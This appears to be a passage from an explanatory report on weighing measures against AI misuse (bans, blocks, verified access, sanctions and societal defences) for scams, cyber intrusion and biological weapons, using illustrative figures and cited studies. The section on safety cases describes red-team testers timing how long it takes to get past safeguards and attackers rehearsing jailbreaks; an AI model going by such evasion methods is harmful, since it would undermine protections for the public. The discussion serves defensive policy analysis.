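An attempt is one try at causing harm, such as a scam aimed at one victim. Counter-terrorism analysts divide the benefits of a measure in a similar way. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism*, from the University of Southern California's research centre CREATE, lists deterrence, lower vulnerability and milder consequences, which match the three terms.

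| Measure | What it mainly changes | What harmless people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Attempts after the ban | The whole service, if the ban is a mistake |
| Referral to the police | Attempts with any tool | Privacy, and for a few an investigation |
| Classifier or fallback | Chance of success | Time and quality, mostly in security and biology |
| Trusted access | Chance of success, which stays low for most attackers but rises for approved impostors | Some privacy, and access for people who can't qualify |
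| Outside defences, such as software patches and bank checks | Chance of success and damage | Little as AI users, but they pay in taxes, fees or delays |

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine detailed models of this kind for cyberattacks, with the number of actors as a separate factor. They broke each attack into steps, estimated the risk without AI, and estimated how AI changed each factor. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

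For one scenario, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates, let them discuss their disagreements and asked again. The experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other factors have no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results. The numbers below are invented, so they are even less suitable for making decisions. They only show how the best mix changes with the kind of harm.

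### Scams, intrusions and biological weapons

Suppose one provider's model, with no safeguards, would add this much harm in a year:

| | Scams | Cyber intrusion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Attempts by each actor | 20,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage per success | $2,000 | $500,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm | $40 million | $200 million | $500 million |

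The provider can ban the actors it finds, block risky requests from everyone, or allow them only from verified users. The effects below already account for people who return or switch to another tool.

Bans avert 32% of the harm from scams, because the provider detects 80% of scammers when 80% of their harm is still to come, and banning them prevents half of that remaining harm. The provider detects half of intruders when half of their harm is still to come, and banning them prevents 60% of the remaining harm, so bans avert 15% of the harm from intrusions. It recognises only one in ten would-be bioweapon makers before they act, and half of those find another way, so bans avert 5% of the harm from bioweapons.

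Blocking averts only 10% of the harm from scams, because an older model can write a flirtatious message just as well. It averts 50% of the harm from intrusion and 60% of the harm from biological weapons. If verified users are exempt, the block doesn't stop attackers who pass the check. The check lets through 20% of scammers, who can buy approved accounts, and 10% of intruders. It also lets through 20% of bioweapon makers, some of whom are real scientists.

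The next table subtracts what each measure costs, mostly to harmless users, from the harm it averts, in millions of dollars:

| Measure | Scams | Cyber intrusion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 13 − 3 = **10** | 30 − 5 = **25** | 25 − 1 = **24** |
| Block for everyone | 4 − 20 = **−16** | 100 − 120 = **−20** | 300 − 50 = **250** |
| Block except for verified users | 3 − 10 = **−7** | 90 − 30 = **60** | 240 − 15 = **225** |

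Bans work best against scams, verification works best against intrusion, and a block for everyone works slightly better than verification against biological weapons. The provider can also combine these measures. After verification reduces the harm from intrusion to $110 million, bans that avert 15% of the remaining harm prevent another $16.5 million and cost $5 million. Bans are worth adding in all three cases because they affect so few harmless people, but on their own they prevent little of the harm from biological weapons.

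Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving any of them halves the harm. So the most important input is the one whose true value could be furthest from its estimate.

For scams, that is probably the share of harm that does not resume after a ban. Banks and police have at least rough figures for victims' losses, but no AI company has published how much fraud resumes. The example assumes that 50% of the remaining harm does not resume, and bans stop being worthwhile if that share is below about 12%.

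For intrusion, the best mix depends on how well a blocked attacker can do with another model. If open-weight models improved enough that blocking averted 15% of the harm instead of 50%, verification would cost $30 million and avert only $27 million in harm. A full block would be better than verification if it cost defenders less than $40 million instead of $120 million.

For biological weapons, the chance of success could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that can reverse the answer:

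| Chance of success | Expected harm | Net benefit of blocking everyone | Net benefit of exempting verified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $2,950 million | $2,385 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $250 million | $225 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | −$20 million | $9 million |

Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether biologists should have to accept a full block. More data on ordinary misuse would not settle the question, because they disagree about an event that may never have happened.

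Expected harm also gives every dollar of loss the same weight. The $500 million in the example is the average of no loss in 1,999 years out of 2,000 and a $1 trillion loss in the other. With losses this concentrated, a society might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. That would favour the full block even if the chance of success were somewhat lower.

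### When attackers react

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) warned that formulas like this one can lead governments to spend money on the wrong defences against terrorism. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) showed how this can happen.

In their example, a terrorist can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the terrorist's obvious choice, so by the formula, the defender should protect heavily against B.

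But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. If it won't, the terrorist switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Defending heavily against B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives. Defending lightly against both saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000 lives.

Someone trying to misuse an AI model can easily do this kind of research by testing a jailbreak many times before relying on it. A provider that puts all its effort into the most likely route, such as plain questions about known viruses, may therefore do worse than one that gives several routes moderate protection. But in a version of the example where research tells the terrorist little, defending heavily against B is still right. When the defender doesn't know what attackers can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing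 the defence with the least bad outcome across the plausible possibilities.

### Before, during and after misuse

The measures so far mostly act before any harm is done. The Misuse Chain, a framework from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also covers what happens during and after the harm. Its stages are access, harm and response, as described earlier (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). At the harm stage, for example, a social media company can limit the spread of a fake video that somebody has already made.

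Measures at the third stage act after the misuse, and they take several forms:

- Sanctions punish the offender and may deter others. American law allows up to ten years in prison for breaking into a computer network, and courts often punish attempts that fail.
- Liability gives companies a reason to invest in prevention. An American law lets credit card customers dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so card issuers have a strong interest in stopping fraud.
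- Compensation helps the victim. Some online marketplaces refund customers who have been scammed even when the law doesn't require it.
- Rule changes make the same trick harder to repeat. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Officials took them seriously until the student owned up. Partly in response, the US government's main website for public comments added tests to keep out automated submissions.

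These measures work well against scams, because a bank can return stolen money and the same gangs keep offending. They are weaker against hackers in countries that won't extradite them. They are weakest against a biological attack, because nobody can compensate the dead and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

Some measures at the first stage mainly support the later ones. A provider can add an invisible watermark to generated images, or keep logs that let the police trace a request with a warrant. Harmless users still get full answers, although logs reduce their privacy. Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best if few people know how it works, as with hidden speed cameras. But Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences can deter attackers. A provider can combine some secrecy with some deterrence by announcing that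 it traces misuse but not explaining how.

To judge whether a measure is worthwhile, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses).

If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys. In the earlier example of false positives, about one of the classifier's flags in 557 is correct. If the classifier removes all the value of the uses it flags, the product exceeds 1 only if a misuse does more than about 556 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the same threshold as before. If fallback still stops the misuse but removes only a tenth of the value for harmless users, the threshold falls to about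 56.

Two of Anderljung and Hazell's case studies have results similar to the invented comparison. In 2021 researchers changed a drug discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. It suggested more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on an ordinary 2015 laptop. Defending everyone against new poisons is hard, so restricting such programs is worthwhile, although others could use the same public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on chemical suppliers probably matter even more. For phishing emails written to fool a particular person, they favour logging suspicious requests and investigating repeat users, because a filter can't easily distinguish such an email from marketing.

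### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

Testers can measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard, but that alone does not show how much harm the safeguard prevents. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that connecting the two needed more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer one way to do it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs is for an imaginary developer, and it works like this:

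1. The developer sets a limit on the expected harm per year.

2. Experts write a set of requests that cover what an attacker would need to ask.

3. Testers try to get answers, and the developer records how many they obtain for each hour spent evading the safeguards. It doesn't actually ban them, which would interrupt the test, but adds the time a ban would have cost. A separate team measures that by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

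4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they would persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage they would do. The developer adds the extra time from the tests and calculates the new risk. It then subtracts the risk that would exist with no AI system at all.

Here is an invented example of the fourth step. Ten novices a year begin an attempt, and each needs 100 answers from the model. Without safeguards, they get five a day and finish in 20 days. Judging by the tests, evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. If half of the novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the number who finish falls from five a year to one every two years. If one in 100 of those who finish causes $10 billion of damage, the expected harm falls from $500 million a year to $50 million, even though a novice who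 persists can still get every answer.

The developer keeps testing after release because somebody may publish a better jailbreak. If the developer expects the estimated risk to exceed the limit, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the risk took about three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to use the model. Clymer and colleagues stress that the month is arbitrary and the simulation uses example values.

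The method suits biological weapons better than the other two harms because it assumes the attacker needs many answers over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests can do serious damage. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not show that a model was safe from misuse by a state laboratory or an experienced scientist.

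Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers would persist, and for biological weapons these estimates could be far off. The method is therefore more convincing for comparing safeguards than for proving that the total risk is low. In the example, the harm falls by a factor of ten whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The developer can largely measure the delay, but still has to guess how long attackers would persist.

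### Three policies and their costs

**One option is to act only on proven offenders.** The criminologist Lawrence Sherman has made the best-known case for concentrating on the worst offenders. In *The power of few*, he proposed that researchers focus their experiments on the small share of people and places that produce the most harm. Sherman (2012) applied similar reasoning to the police, who have an obligation to use scarce resources rationally. He was not writing about AI, and he did not argue for dropping all other measures.

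One advantage of this policy for AI is that people lose access because of something they did. A nurse doesn't get worse answers on the chance that another user is a poisoner. The policy also suits the misuse that providers see most often in their investigations, such as organised fraud.

A provider that waits for an offence before it acts does not protect the first victims. It will also be constantly tempted to move from proven offenders to likely ones. *The geography of pre-criminal space* describes how British policy against radicalisation borrowed public health categories, including one for people who seem likely to fall ill. Homel objects to targeting likely offenders because predictions about individuals are weak and labelling someone a risk can itself harm them. He prefers programmes open to everyone in poor communities, although he considers the right balance an open question.

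For some severe risks, Anderljung and Hazell support **restricting the capability for everyone**. They compare this to the way governments try to limit who can get nuclear weapons, because the weapons are so hard to defend against. Unlike banning a user, restricting the capability can stop someone with no record of misuse. That matters when the harm is a pandemic, because no later punishment or payment could make up for it.

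A blanket restriction applies the same rule to everyone, but virologists lose far more from it than accountants do. Patients who need a new drug may lose more than either, and they have no say in the decision. Exemptions for verified scientists reduce the total loss, but a larger share of what remains falls on people at small or unknown institutions.

**Spending on society's defences.** Clymer and colleagues cite Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues for the argument that AI could strengthen society's defences enough to make a model safe overall even if some people misuse it. Interest in these defences has grown as the limits of prevention have become clearer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience one of its four main areas because prevention alone was not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples of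 such defences, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks, and teaching people to recognise fake content.

Defences work whichever model the attacker uses, including an open-weight model on a private computer. Suppose the provider in the invented example accounts for a tenth of all scam losses, so the total is $400 million. If banks averted 10% of that by delaying suspicious transfers, they would save $40 million, which is the most the provider could save by stopping every scammer on its service. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) makes a similar argument for biology, where DNA suppliers can screen orders without knowing anything about the AI system the customer used.

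The main weakness of relying on defence is that it can be much harder than attack. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that making and releasing a biological weapon with AI may be far easier than developing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current defensive efforts uneven and largely untested. Even supporters of defences rarely want them to replace other measures. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for defences because of open-weight models, says they must "reinforce, not replace" attempts to govern AI.

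Defences also shift the burden from AI companies to the public. Taxpayers fund the vaccines, bank customers wait longer for transfers, and pensioners have to learn that a grandchild's voice on the phone may be fake. Rich countries and large firms will usually get protection first. Governments could make AI companies pay part of the cost, as the credit card rule makes banks pay for fraud, but someone would have to decide how much of the harm each company's model had caused.
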